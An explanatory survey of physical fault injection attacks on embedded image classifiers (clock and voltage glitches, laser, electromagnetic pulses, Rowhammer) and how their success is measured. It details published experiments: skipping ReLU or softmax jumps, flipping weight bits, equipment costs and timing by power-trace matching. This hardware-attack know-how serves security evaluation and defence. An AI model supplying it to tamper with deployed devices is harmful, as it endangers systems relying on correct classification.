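# Untargeted misclassification attacks on image classifiers through physical faults, and how they are measured

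## What a physical fault attack on an image classifier is

A physical fault attack on an image classifier deliberately disturbs the hardware running the classifier to make it return the wrong label for an unaltered picture. The attacker can use methods such as a laser shot, a magnetic pulse or an irregular clock signal to cause an error in a number or a step of the chip's computation, which is called fault injection. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one.

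The technique comes from cryptography. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) recounts how Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 that faults could break an implementation of the RSA cipher. *SoK*, an introductory survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), traces the literature on accidental faults back further, to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays that upset satellite circuits. Neural networks became a target much later. The earliest physical experiment in the overview in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) dates from 2018 and used a laser. By then classifiers had begun to move from data centres onto small chips in robots, vehicles and factory equipment, where an attacker may be able to get close to the device.

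### From an image to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sums. The outputs of this function, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

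The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1 to z_K of a classifier with K labels into K positive numbers that add up to 1:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

The outputs of the softmax function serve as the probabilities of the labels, as Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cat", "dog" and "ship", and gives a picture the logits 5, 3 and 1. Softmax takes the exponentials of the logits, about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The final step, argmax, picks the label with the highest probability, here "cat".

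Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a device can leave it out and apply argmax directly to the logits. The label depends only on which score is highest, so a fault can change the scores substantially without changing the label. In the example, "cat" leads "dog" by 2. A fault that lowers the "cat" score by 1.5 cuts its probability from 0.87 to 0.59, but the label is still "cat". A fault that lowers it by 2.5 changes the label to "dog".

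### From a disturbed transistor to a wrong label

A digital chip works in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. Between two ticks of the clock, signals travel through a block of transistors. At the next tick a row of flip-flops, cells that hold one bit each, stores whatever has arrived. The signals therefore have to arrive in time. Richter-Brockmann, Sasdrich and Güneysu, in *Revisiting Fault Adversary Models*, write the condition as

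```
T_clk + δ ≥ t_logic,max + t_clkq + t_setup
```

T_clk is the time between ticks, and δ (the clock skew) is the small difference in when the tick reaches different parts of the chip. On the right-hand side, t_logic,max is the longest travel time through the transistors, t_clkq is the delay of the flip-flop, and t_setup is the short time a signal must hold steady before the tick. If a tick comes early, the left-hand side shrinks. If the supply voltage drops, the transistors switch more slowly and the right-hand side grows. In both cases, a flip-flop may store a signal before it has settled, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse.

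The effect of a flipped bit depends on what the bit belonged to. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) explains why the number format matters so much when the bit is part of a weight. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has a sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 bits for a fraction m, and the value is (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m. A weight of 0.5 has e = 126. If the highest exponent bit flips, e becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38, which is large enough to dominate every sum it enters. Many small devices instead store weights as 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. In that format, the worst single flip changes 50 into −78, which is a large but bounded error.

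A persistent fault corrupts a weight in memory and affects later images until someone reloads the model. A fault can also change a weight as the processor reads it, leaving the stored copy intact. Dumont and colleagues demonstrated this on a microcontroller, a small self-contained processor, by using a laser to change bits as they were read from flash memory.

An activation exists only while the chip is processing one image, so an error in it normally disappears with that image. ReLU may remove the error even sooner. For example, if a fault changes an input to ReLU from −3 to −40, the output is still zero.

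The fault may also hit the program. In a laser experiment that Hommes and colleagues describe, the chip skipped a jump instruction in the code for ReLU, which could switch off a neuron (one unit of a layer) whatever its input was. On larger accelerators, a fault can also hit configuration data, such as scaling factors and the descriptors that direct data to the right place in memory. An outside observer often cannot tell which of these a fault has hit. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a USB accelerator for neural networks and found corruption that lasted until they reloaded the model. The fault could have hit the weights, instructions or configuration data, and they could not tell from their measurements which it was.

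A fault can have three outcomes for the user. The label may stay the same, because the error was small or because the thousands of other numbers in the network outweighed it. The label may be wrong while the device reports no error, which is a silent misclassification. Or the device may crash, hang or return an error message, typically because the fault hit something that controls the program or the connection to the host computer. The same pulse can lead to any of the three. Kučerák and colleagues repeated a pulse 256 times at fixed settings while the accelerator ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and measured accuracy on 512 test images each time. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal in 122 trials and changed by more than that in 86, nearly always because it collapsed. The device failed in the other 48.

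### Five ways of causing faults

A **clock glitch** is a brief irregularity in the clock signal, such as a tick that comes too early. It directly violates the timing condition above. The attacker must control the clock that feeds the chip. Breier and Hou regard this as the simplest method and mention a platform that costs less than 130 dollars, but they rule it out for devices that generate their clock internally. A phase-locked loop, a circuit that derives the chip's working clock from a reference signal, is a weaker obstacle. Richter-Brockmann and colleagues cite a successful attack on a microcontroller that had one, but such an attack works only if the chip keeps computing when the loop loses its lock on the reference.

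In a **voltage glitch**, the attacker briefly changes the supply voltage, which slows the transistors and upsets the chip's timing. The attacker needs little more than a wire on the supply line. Breier and Hou report that attackers broke the protected enclaves of Intel and AMD processors with a $30 circuit board, though they also had deep knowledge of the processors. The supply feeds the whole chip, so it is hard to aim the fault at one component. Liu and colleagues treat clock and voltage glitches as a single method because the two produced identical faults in experiments. Some devices also let software set the processor's voltage and frequency. The CLKSCREW attack exploited this on a Nexus 6 phone without extra equipment.

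In **electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI)**, a pulse generator sends a short burst of current through a small coil, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring. Researchers first attributed the resulting faults to timing errors. Later work, summarised by Richter-Brockmann and colleagues, suggests that the faults arise in the flip-flops. The pulse pulls down both the clock and the data signal, and if the clock recovers first, the flip-flop stores the wrong bit. According to Liu and colleagues, both mechanisms may occur together. The coil must be very close to the chip, about a millimetre or less in experiments by Breier, Kučerák and Hou, but the attacker needs no electrical contact and can usually leave the chip's package closed. The ChipSHOUTER, a common commercial generator, cost about 3,300 dollars in 2022, while stronger generators cost 10,000 to 20,000.

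Laser light with enough energy frees electric charge inside a transistor, and the resulting brief current can change the transistor's output. Lasers are the most precise method in common use. Dumont and colleagues could set the bits of a 32-bit word to 1, one after another, by moving the laser spot along one axis of a flash memory. The light has to reach the silicon, so the attacker must open the package, usually from the back, and sometimes grind the silicon thinner, which can destroy the chip. A commercial laser bench costs tens of thousands of dollars, although Breier and Hou cite a home-made one for less than $500.

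**Rowhammer** exploits DRAM, the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge that must be refreshed regularly. If a program reads the same row of memory repeatedly, cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster than the refresh restores it, and bits flip. In the 2014 experiments that introduced the attack, as few as 139,000 reads were enough. The attacker needs to run code on the machine, or in one variant only to send it network packets, but needs no equipment or physical access. The hard part is getting the victim's data into a vulnerable memory cell. Although software causes the fault, the fault itself is physical, so Rowhammer has similar effects to the other four methods but requires a different kind of access.

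### Untargeted and targeted attacks, formally

Let f(x) be the label that the undisturbed classifier returns for an image x, and let y be the correct label. Assume that the classifier gets this image right, so f(x) = y. Let f′(x) be the label that the same device returns for the same image under a fault. Then

```
untargeted success:   f′(x) ≠ y
targeted success:     f′(x) = t,   for a label t ≠ y chosen in advance
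```

In both cases f′(x) must be one of the K labels. A crashed device returns no label, so a crash counts as neither kind of success.

The condition f(x) = y is needed because classifiers make mistakes even without a fault. With no pulse, ResNet-50 correctly labeled 78% of the 512 images that Kučerák and colleagues used. Without the condition, the other 22% would count as successful untargeted attacks.

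Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa. Breier and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that the attacker obtains either "a random class output" or "a specific class output". The word "random" can mislead, since an untargeted attack may well produce the same wrong label every time. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) uses "targeted" differently, to refer to the class that the attack suppresses, as Hommes and colleagues point out.

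A targeted attack can need many more attempts than an untargeted one. Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) attacked the Neural Compute Stick 2 with electromagnetic pulses, and Hommes and colleagues report that 21% of the injections succeeded. If that were the untargeted success rate for a classifier with 10 labels, and the nine wrong labels were equally likely, each would appear in 21/9, or about 2.3%, of attempts. An attacker would then need about 5 attempts on average to cause any error, and about 43 to produce one particular wrong label. With 1,000 labels, the number in the standard ImageNet benchmark, the targeted rate would fall to about 0.02%.

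Real wrong labels are not spread evenly, so 2.3% is a point of comparison and should not be read as an estimate for any real device. In general

```
targeted rate for t = untargeted rate × share of the wrong labels that are t
```

Because the shares add up to 1, the average over the nine possible targets for images of one class is 2.3% however uneven the spread is. An uneven spread only makes some targets easier to reach and others harder. The overview by Hommes and colleagues includes an extreme case, a clock-glitch attack that cuts short the loop that computes softmax, so that every input is classified as class 0. An attacker who wants class 0 then succeeds as often as one who wants any error, and an attacker who wants class 7 never succeeds.

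Even when a fault makes a classifier favor some labels, this is of little use to a targeted attacker who cannot predict which ones. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output of ResNet-50 after 22 pulses that had ruined its accuracy. After 12 of them, the classifier assigned every image to a single class, but that class varied between pulses with the same settings. After the other 10, the predictions still covered about 350 classes, and the most frequent class accounted for roughly 8% of the images, compared with 0.4% for the intact model.

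### How altered images differ

Most research on fooling image classifiers concerns adversarial examples, where the attacker changes the image and leaves the device alone. Dumont and colleagues define this attack as a search for the smallest change that turns x into an image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). It can also be untargeted or targeted, and the vocabulary of fault attacks comes partly from it. In the notation above, an adversarial example gives f(x′), the output of the normal classifier on an altered image, while a fault attack gives f′(x), the output of the disturbed classifier on the unaltered image.

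An adversarial example will generally fool every device that runs the same model, and anyone who keeps the image can examine it afterwards. After a fault attack, the saved image is ordinary, and an undisturbed device running the same model will label it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly reserves the term "evasion" for attacks that modify the input and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The usage is not settled, since Breier and colleagues apply the term to misclassification caused by faults.

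A fault can also alter the image after it has entered the device. Dumont and colleagues simulated this with a small picture of a horse. They selected 10 sensitive pixels, tried every single-bit flip in them and found 19 that changed the label. Such a flip inside the chip would be a fault attack by the definition above, because the hardware introduces the error and the picture in front of the camera stays the same. However, the search for the right bit comes from the literature on altered images.

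### What the attacker knows and controls

Research on adversarial examples also supplied the terms white-box and black-box. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can perhaps only submit inputs and receive predictions. Gray-box covers everything in between. These definitions mainly concern knowledge of the model. They don't specify whether the attacker knows how a particular chip runs it, which is what a fault attacker most needs to know.

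It is therefore better to treat knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of how the device runs it. In a black-box fault attack, the attacker sees the device's inputs and outputs but not how it executes the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows both the model and the code or circuit that runs it. A black-box attacker may still know the model completely. For example, anyone can download ResNet-50 with all its weights and load it onto a Neural Compute Stick 2, but Intel has not published the chip's layout, and the device has no documented interface for reading its internal state. An attacker may also know the code but not the model, as when a manufacturer runs a secret model with a public software library.

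An attacker who knows the implementation can work out where a fault would be useful. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to run a parameter search, trying many positions, timings and pulse strengths until some combination causes an error.

An attacker may know exactly which instruction to hit but be unable to hit it at the right moment. Dumont and colleagues knew which instruction to hit because they wrote the test program themselves, and they synchronised the laser with the clock cycle in which the processor read the data. Kučerák and colleagues triggered their pulses with software messages sent through a network connection and a USB link, which they estimated added a delay on the order of milliseconds. The processor that Dumont and colleagues used ran at 7.4 million cycles per second, so a single millisecond covers 7,400 cycles. Timing this loose rules out an attack on a chosen instruction,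 or even on a chosen layer of the network. It matters much less when the target is data that stays in the device. Kučerák and colleagues also fired pulses at the accelerator while it was idle with a model loaded, and the classifications that followed were often wrong.

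## Laser and electromagnetic attacks on microcontrollers whose code is known

The first physical attacks on neural networks avoided the problem of timing the fault because the researchers compiled the program themselves. They added instructions that changed the voltage on one of the chip's pins just before the step they wanted to hit, and this trigger signal made a laser or pulse generator fire after a fixed delay. They also knew the model's weights, so these were white-box attacks.

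Most early experiments relied on the instruction skip, a fault that makes the processor carry on as if one instruction did not exist. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, explain that a laser can change bits in the code of an instruction, turning it into a different instruction or one that does nothing. An electromagnetic pulse can have the same effect. A skip can do a lot of damage if the skipped instruction is a jump, because jumps determine which part of the program runs next.

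### Silencing a neuron with a laser

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) attacked the ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino UNO hobby board. They programmed it with three versions of a small network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The versions used different activation functions in the hidden layer (ReLU, sigmoid or tanh), and all three ended in softmax.

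The trigger pin went to 5 volts when the chip began to compute an activation function. Some of these functions took more than 2,000 instructions, at 62.5 nanoseconds each. The team fired the laser once per run of the function, moving the shot through the whole period in small steps, and watched for a change in the output class. They then compared the time of each successful shot with the compiled code to find which instruction the chip had skipped.

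For ReLU it was a jump. In words, the code for one neuron runs as follows:

```
1  if the neuron's sum is 0 or less, jump to line 4
2  copy the sum into the output
3  jump to line 5                     <- the chip skips this line
4  set the output to 0
5  continue with the next neuron
```

Suppose the sum is 3.2. Normally the chip copies 3.2 into the output and then jumps over line 4. If the fault skips the jump, the chip executes line 4 and overwrites the 3.2 with zero, so the neuron outputs zero whatever its input. If the sum is negative, the chip goes straight to line 4 anyway, so the fault changes nothing.

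For sigmoid, the skipped instruction was the one that reverses the sign of the neuron's sum a before the exponential:

```
normal:    y  = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))
faulted:   y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(a)) = 1 − y
```

If a fault skips the sign reversal in the sigmoid code, the output for a = 2 drops from 0.88 to 0.12. The tanh code contains the same sign reversal, and skipping it turns an output y into −y. Faults in ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all led to misclassifications.

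Faults in softmax produced no untargeted successes. The chip returned either nothing or invalid values, and Breier and colleagues could not work out what had gone wrong inside it. Softmax is also an unpromising target because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, as Dumont and colleagues pointed out in 2021. They suggested attacking the weights or biases just before it instead. Other teams did later change labels with clock glitches that cut short the loop inside softmax. Breier and colleagues' 2018 paper proposed a targeted attack just before softmax but did not carry it out. Flipping one exponent bit of an output neuron's score would turn 2.43 into 622.08, and the network would almost certainly choose that neuron's label.

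The physical experiment involved no images. Breier and colleagues describe the network on the chip as random and mention no dataset, so "misclassification" can only mean that the fault changed the output class. They mapped the area of the chip where skips succeeded, about 50 by 70 micrometres, but did not report what share of the shots worked.

The success rates in the paper come from a simulation. The team trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Each network had four hidden layers, with between 15 and 80 neurons in the last, and classified at least 96.6% of the test pictures correctly. The team then applied the faults seen on the chip to randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer and counted how many of 800 inputs the network misclassified. To push the misclassification rate above 50%, an attacker had to fault at least half of the neurons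 in that layer for sigmoid and tanh, and at least three quarters for ReLU. ReLU probably needs more faults because silencing a neuron whose output is already zero has no effect.

With 80 neurons, this means 40 to 60 faults while the chip processes one picture. The laser experiment injected only one fault per run of the activation function, so it does not show that a series of 40 to 60 faults is feasible. The simulated success rate also fell as the layer grew, which suggests that attacks of this kind may work less well on larger networks.

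*Security Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Laser Fault Injection* (Hou, Breier and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of choosing which neurons to fault. Dumont and colleagues summarise two of them. The first looks for a single neuron whose failure alone changes the label, but such a neuron may not exist. The second uses many faults and needed to hit up to 40% of the neurons to reach a misclassification rate of 50%. These figures are simulated too, and the laser results supplied only the type of fault. The group's 2021 follow-up, *Physical Security of Deep Learning on Edge Devices*, searched for the most effective fault locations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best solutions. This made the simulated attacker stronger, but such a search requires good knowledge of the network.

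### One skipped instruction in a complete image classifier

Gaine and colleagues moved to a more realistic target, a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a complete image classifier. The classifier was a convolutional network, whose first layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image to detect patterns. It sorted Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale images of clothing into ten classes and stored its roughly 71,000 parameters as 8-bit integers. The researchers used NNoM, an open-source library for running networks on microcontrollers, so they could read all of the code.

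They measured the attack's success by accuracy on a fixed set of 100 images, of which the undisturbed device classified 77 correctly. This was the lowest score among several sets they tried (the highest was 88%), partly because of an overflow error in the library. They report that the faults had similar effects on the other sets.

To find where to aim, they first ran a test program that repeatedly subtracted 1 from a register. If the final value was too high, the chip had skipped a subtraction. Electromagnetic pulses caused such skips only within an area of 200 by 100 micrometres, about one eight-hundredth of the chip's surface. The laser worked at different positions. In the attacks on the network, instructions inserted in the program produced the trigger, and an adjustable delay determined which instruction was attacked.

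The program applied the first convolutional layer's 32 kernels one after another in a loop. After each kernel, a jump instruction sent the processor back for the next one. If the chip skipped the jump, the loop ended early and the remaining kernels never ran. In simulation, leaving the loop at the 17th kernel hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 75% and 82%. Gaine and colleagues suggest that this is because the first kernels happened to capture most of the useful features. Leaving the loop earlier lowered accuracy more.

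The results with electromagnetic pulses followed the simulation closely, apart from two kinds of exception. Some pulses failed to cause a skip, which left accuracy a few points higher than predicted. At the 14th and 19th kernels, the board sometimes crashed and accuracy fell sharply. Those two drops partly reflect device failures, so counting them entirely as misclassifications would overstate the attack's effect. With the laser, the team found it very hard to hit a chosen round of the loop and tested only the first kernel. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

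A skip in the first rounds made the device return the previous image's label, because the chip kept that image's results in its working memory and the layer did not overwrite them. Gaine and colleagues warn that a face-recognition system could admit an unauthorised person who follows an authorised one, and they recommend clearing the memory between images. An attacker who can choose the preceding image could, in principle, also choose which wrong label the device returns, although the experiment measured only accuracy.

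**The bias addition.** The next target was the instruction that stores a neuron's bias in the first of the two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer. In the simulated attack the program stored a memory address in place of the bias, and this much larger number then dominated the neuron's sum. The laser had a similar effect, while electromagnetic pulses produced other wrong values. A single fault was enough to reduce accuracy substantially:

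| Method | No fault | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 77% | 38% | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Laser | 77% | 37% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| EMFI | 77% | 40% | 37% | 56% | 35% |

Results for the layer's other 20 neurons were comparable. Accuracy under attack gives a minimum rate of untargeted success. With neuron 1 under laser attack, at most 26 of the 77 originally correct images kept their label. If no run crashed, the fault therefore changed at least 51 of the 77 (66%) to a wrong label. The rate is higher if the fault also corrected any of the 23 images that were originally misclassified.

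The wrong labels tended to favour one class. With a fault in neuron 0, the classifier labelled about 50 of the 100 images "T-shirt", whichever method caused the fault. About half the images still received other labels, and an attacker would need to find a neuron that favours the desired one, so Gaine and colleagues go too far in concluding that an attacker can easily force a prediction by choosing which bias to hit. Hommes and colleagues list the attack as untargeted. In a simulation with another library, ARM's CMSIS-NN, one skip in the first layer came closer to forcing an output, producing "T-shirt" for 98 of 100 images.

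One low-overhead defence against the bias attack is to reset the bias whenever the neuron's output leaves the range from −2,048 to 2,048. In simulation, this restored the original accuracy for the four neurons tested.

Finally, the team attacked the activation function, ReLU, in the same layer. They made the chip skip the step that sets negative values to zero, so that these values passed through unchanged. Their simulations had shown that this did more harm than silencing neurons, the fault used in the 2018 experiment. Accuracy fell only to 74%, both in simulation and with the laser, which fits the earlier finding that faults in ReLU must hit many neurons to have much effect.

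With electromagnetic pulses, accuracy fell further, to 61%. Some neurons output zero when they should have output a positive value, so the pulses had apparently caused both kinds of ReLU fault. Across the bias and ReLU attacks, the laser results differed from the simulation by at most one percentage point, which is one image in this test set. The electromagnetic results differed by up to 16 points, in both directions. Gaine and colleagues attribute the difference to the pulse's lower spatial precision, which makes its effects harder to repeat. Simulating a clean skip therefore predicts the results of a laser attack fairly well, but those of an electromagnetic attack poorly.

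### Changing weights as the processor reads them

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023), Dumont, Hector and colleagues attacked the weights and left the instructions intact. They built on their 2021 laser experiment, which changed bits as they moved from flash memory to the processor. That experiment used a short test program, not a neural network, and could only change bits from 0 to 1.

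*Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) explains why a laser can make a chip read a 0 in flash memory as a 1, but not the reverse. Each memory cell is a transistor that stores a bit as the presence or absence of trapped charge. To read it, the chip measures the current on a wire and compares it with a reference. A cell without trapped charge lets a large current through, which the chip reads as 1, while a charged cell lets little through, which it reads as 0. Laser light on a transistor connected to the same wire adds current. If this lifts the total above the reference, the chip reads a 0 as a 1. A 1 still reads as 1 because its current is already above the reference.

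Which bit changes depends on the position of the laser along one axis of the memory, and which weight it belongs to depends on the moment of the shot. The 2022 slides give the example of a weight of 32, or 00100000 in binary. Setting each of its bits to 1 in turn, from the highest to the lowest, gives

```
−96   96   32   48   40   36   34   33
```

The third value is unchanged because that bit was already 1. Setting the highest bit does the most damage because it carries the sign, so setting it subtracts 128 from a positive weight. Negative weights already have a 1 there, so this fault doesn't change them.

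The main target in 2023 was an MNIST classifier on a 32-bit Cortex-M3 microcontroller. It was much simpler than the network Gaine and colleagues attacked, with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons and 620 parameters in total. A standard compression step reduced each picture to 50 numbers, and the classifier's normal accuracy was 92%. The team placed the trigger in the C code directly before the line that loads a weight and checked the fault by sending the weight's value to a computer before and after the shot.

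Dumont and colleagues first fired the laser at every weight the processor read, while moving it across the memory. The largest fall in accuracy they reported was 65.5%, with 25 changed bits. A single laser spot could reach only a quarter of the weights for each picture, because the memory stores four 8-bit weights in each 32-bit word and the spot affects one bit position of the word at a time. Adding a second spot doubled the share to half.

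To do more damage with fewer faults, the researchers adapted the Bit-Flip Attack, which searches for the most harmful bits in a network's weights. The algorithm uses a small set of examples to calculate the gradient for each bit, which is the rate at which the network's error changes with that bit. The adapted version discards bits that are already 1 and bits outside the laser's current reach. It sets the most harmful remaining bit to 1, recalculates, and repeats until it has set 20 bits. In the simulation, the best place to aim was the highest bit of the second weight in each word. The researchers then fired the laser only when the processor read one of the 20 selected weights.

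Changing five bits, or 0.1% of all the bits in the model, reduced mean accuracy over 100 classifications from 92% to 39%. Changing ten reduced it to 25%, and further faults made no difference. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the laser than in the simulation, perhaps because the laser spot also affected neighbouring memory cells. When the team repeated an initial test on four weights with different values, the same bits were affected each time.

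Faulting even five bits takes work, because each fault lasts for only one reading of a weight and the attacker has to fire a new series of shots for every picture. The network was also tiny by current standards. Dumont and colleagues see the difficulty of attacking larger models as working out how a more complex chip arranges its memory. They argue that model size is not the obstacle, since simulated attacks of this type have worked on networks with millions of parameters.

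### What the code and the trigger made possible

Access to the code let these researchers explain their results and choose their targets. In 2018 the team could trace a wrong output to a single skipped jump because they knew when the shot had landed and what the processor was doing at that moment. Gaine and colleagues could simulate a skip before attempting it, which let them pick the instructions where one fault would do the most damage.

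Knowledge of the model mattered most for the attack on weights. The gradient calculation needs every weight and some labelled examples, and its result helps only an attacker who can fire at 20 particular readings out of hundreds. Dumont and colleagues therefore describe themselves as evaluators, who test a device against the strongest plausible attacker.

All of this depended on the trigger, and a signal at the start of the classification would have been less useful. The time a chip needs to process an image varies, as Dumont and colleagues noted in 2021, so the timing error can build up before the program reaches the later layers. A trigger directly before the target instruction removes this error, but a finished product will not normally provide one.

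Gaine and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a possible solution for later work. The loops in a neural network give off a recognisable electromagnetic pattern, which an attacker could detect with a second probe and use to start timing the attack. The first attack on a commercial accelerator did not use an exact trigger.

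## Clock glitches and the line between untargeted and targeted attacks

An attacker using a laser or a coil has to control both where and when it fires. A clock glitch disturbs every circuit that runs on the affected clock, so the attacker can aim it only by its timing. The attacker's control over the wrong label depends on what the chip is computing when the glitch arrives. Glitches in early layers produce labels the attacker did not choose, while glitches in the last few steps can give the attacker some control. Several teams have called this partial control "targeted", although most of their attacks do not let the attacker pick a particular wrong label in advance.

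### Glitches during the multiplications

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection*, attacked an accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. They inserted brief glitches into the clock while the accelerator computed convolutional layers, and tested nine classifiers trained on ImageNet. Without knowing anything about the classifiers, they glitched 10% of the clock cycles and made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images. Picking one of the 1,000 labels at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the glitches had destroyed nearly all the information about the picture.

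When the team knew the model and the input images, they could make ResNet-50 misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of the cycles. This knowledge let them avoid most of the glitches, but it did not let them choose the label, and Hommes and colleagues list the attack as untargeted. An error in a convolutional layer passes through all the later layers before it affects the scores, which makes the final label hard to predict.

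An attacker who spreads glitches over a tenth of the computation does not need precise timing, but does need access to the hardware. Hommes and colleagues point out that the clock-glitch attacks on accelerators all assume an attacker who has the hardware design and can modify the internal clock. An attacker with "no knowledge about the models" therefore still knows the hardware design.

### Cutting the softmax loop short

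On a microcontroller, softmax is a short program. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, used a version that runs as follows for K labels with scores z[0] to z[K−1]:

```
1  set all outputs O[0] to O[K−1] to 0; set sum to 0; set k to 0
2  O[k] = exp(z[k]); add O[k] to sum
3  add 1 to k; if k < K, jump back to line 2     <- the chip skips this jump
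4  divide every output by sum
```

Suppose a picture of a dog gets the scores 1 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 3 for "ship". Normally line 2 runs three times and gives 2.7, 148.4 and 20.1. After the division, "dog" has a probability of 0.867. If the chip skips the jump after the first pass, the outputs are 2.7, 0 and 0, and the sum is 2.7. The division then gives 1, 0 and 0, so the label is "cat".

The first label wins however low its score was, because an exponential is always greater than zero. In one example from an earlier preprint by the same group, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the undisturbed classifier gave a handwritten 1 a probability of 0.99995 of being a 1 and about one in ten billion of being a 0, the lowest of all ten digits. After the glitch, it gave 0 a probability of exactly 1.

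Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, had already attacked softmax in this way on an 8-bit microcontroller. Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 11.2% under that attack, while the 2024 preprint reports a misclassification rate of 98.6%. The two figures are compatible if there were ten equally common classes and the 98.6% refers to images outside the first class. The classifier would then be right on the 10% of images in the first class and on 1.4% of the others, or 11.3% in total.

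Lee and colleagues moved the attack to a 32-bit microcontroller and ran it on 10,000 MNIST images. Accuracy fell from 95.88% to 16.09%, or to 7.77% without images of the digit 0. They also write that the device classified 1,069 images correctly, which would be 10.69%, but the 7.77% figure fits 16.09% better. Some of the fall came from device failures, which they show separately from the wrong labels.

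They then tested three larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Accuracy under attack was 10.61% for InceptionNet, 10.92% for ResNet and 10.00% for VGGNet. A device that always returns the first label is right on one CIFAR-10 picture in ten, so an accuracy of 10% does not mean that a tenth of the glitches failed. When a picture belongs to the first class, the fault produces the correct label, so the glitch cannot count as a success.

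**Why a fixed label is not a free choice.** The attacker can let the loop run for longer before cutting it short. If it ends after m passes, only the first m labels have outputs above zero, and the device returns the one with the highest score:

```
f′(x) = the label k with the highest z[k] among k = 0, ..., m−1
```

With m = 1 there is only one candidate. The preprint also reports a glitch on the fourth pass, which left the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as candidates. The device then misclassified all images of the digits 4 to 9. An attacker can use this glitch to turn a 7 into a 3 only if 3 scores higher than 0, 1 and 2. The digit 9 is a candidate only if the loop runs to the end, in which case there is no fault. The attacker can therefore guarantee only the first label in the list, and whoever built the classifier chose that label. The preprint concludes that the attacker "cannot fully control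 the misclassification into a particular class".

Classifiers with only two labels are an exception. Many of them use a single sigmoid output, and Lee and colleagues glitched the instruction that reverses the sign of its input, the same instruction that a laser had skipped in 2018. The glitch turns the output y into 1 − y, which swaps the two labels. Accuracy fell from 100% to 1.2% on images of the digits 0 and 1, and from 96.25% to 1.1% for InceptionNet on pictures of cats and dogs. Since each picture has only one possible wrong label, every successful untargeted attack is also a targeted one. However, the attacker cannot use this fault to force the same label on every picture, because it swaps the labels in both directions.

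**Knowledge and timing.** The attack works whatever the weights are, so the attacker does not need to know the model, but they do need to know the code because the glitch has to hit one particular jump. Lee and colleagues wrote and compiled the program themselves and describe their scenario as white-box.

Both teams found the right moment without a trigger signal from the program. They recorded the chip's power consumption during softmax in advance and compared this reference g, which has N samples, with the incoming signal h:

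```
SAD(k) = |g(1) − h(1+k)| + |g(2) − h(2+k)| + ... + |g(N) − h(N+k)|
```

SAD stands for "sum of absolute differences". A low SAD means the incoming signal resembles the reference, so the equipment fires the glitch a fixed delay after the SAD drops below a threshold. An, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Fault Attacks on DNN Model Using Slope-based SAD Pattern Matching* that false matches are a problem. They gave less weight to differences at points where both signals were rising or both were falling, which raised the precision of a softmax attack from 66.81% to 96.92% on the same type of microcontroller.

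A clock glitch may not always act by skipping an instruction. For a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks*, Alkema (2024) glitched a small MNIST classifier and then tried to reproduce the faults in a debugger. This proved difficult, and Alkema concluded that the fault may be more complicated than a skip. In the softmax attack, however, the outputs support a skip, because the first label has a probability of exactly 1 and the other nine have 0, as they would if the loop had ended after one pass.

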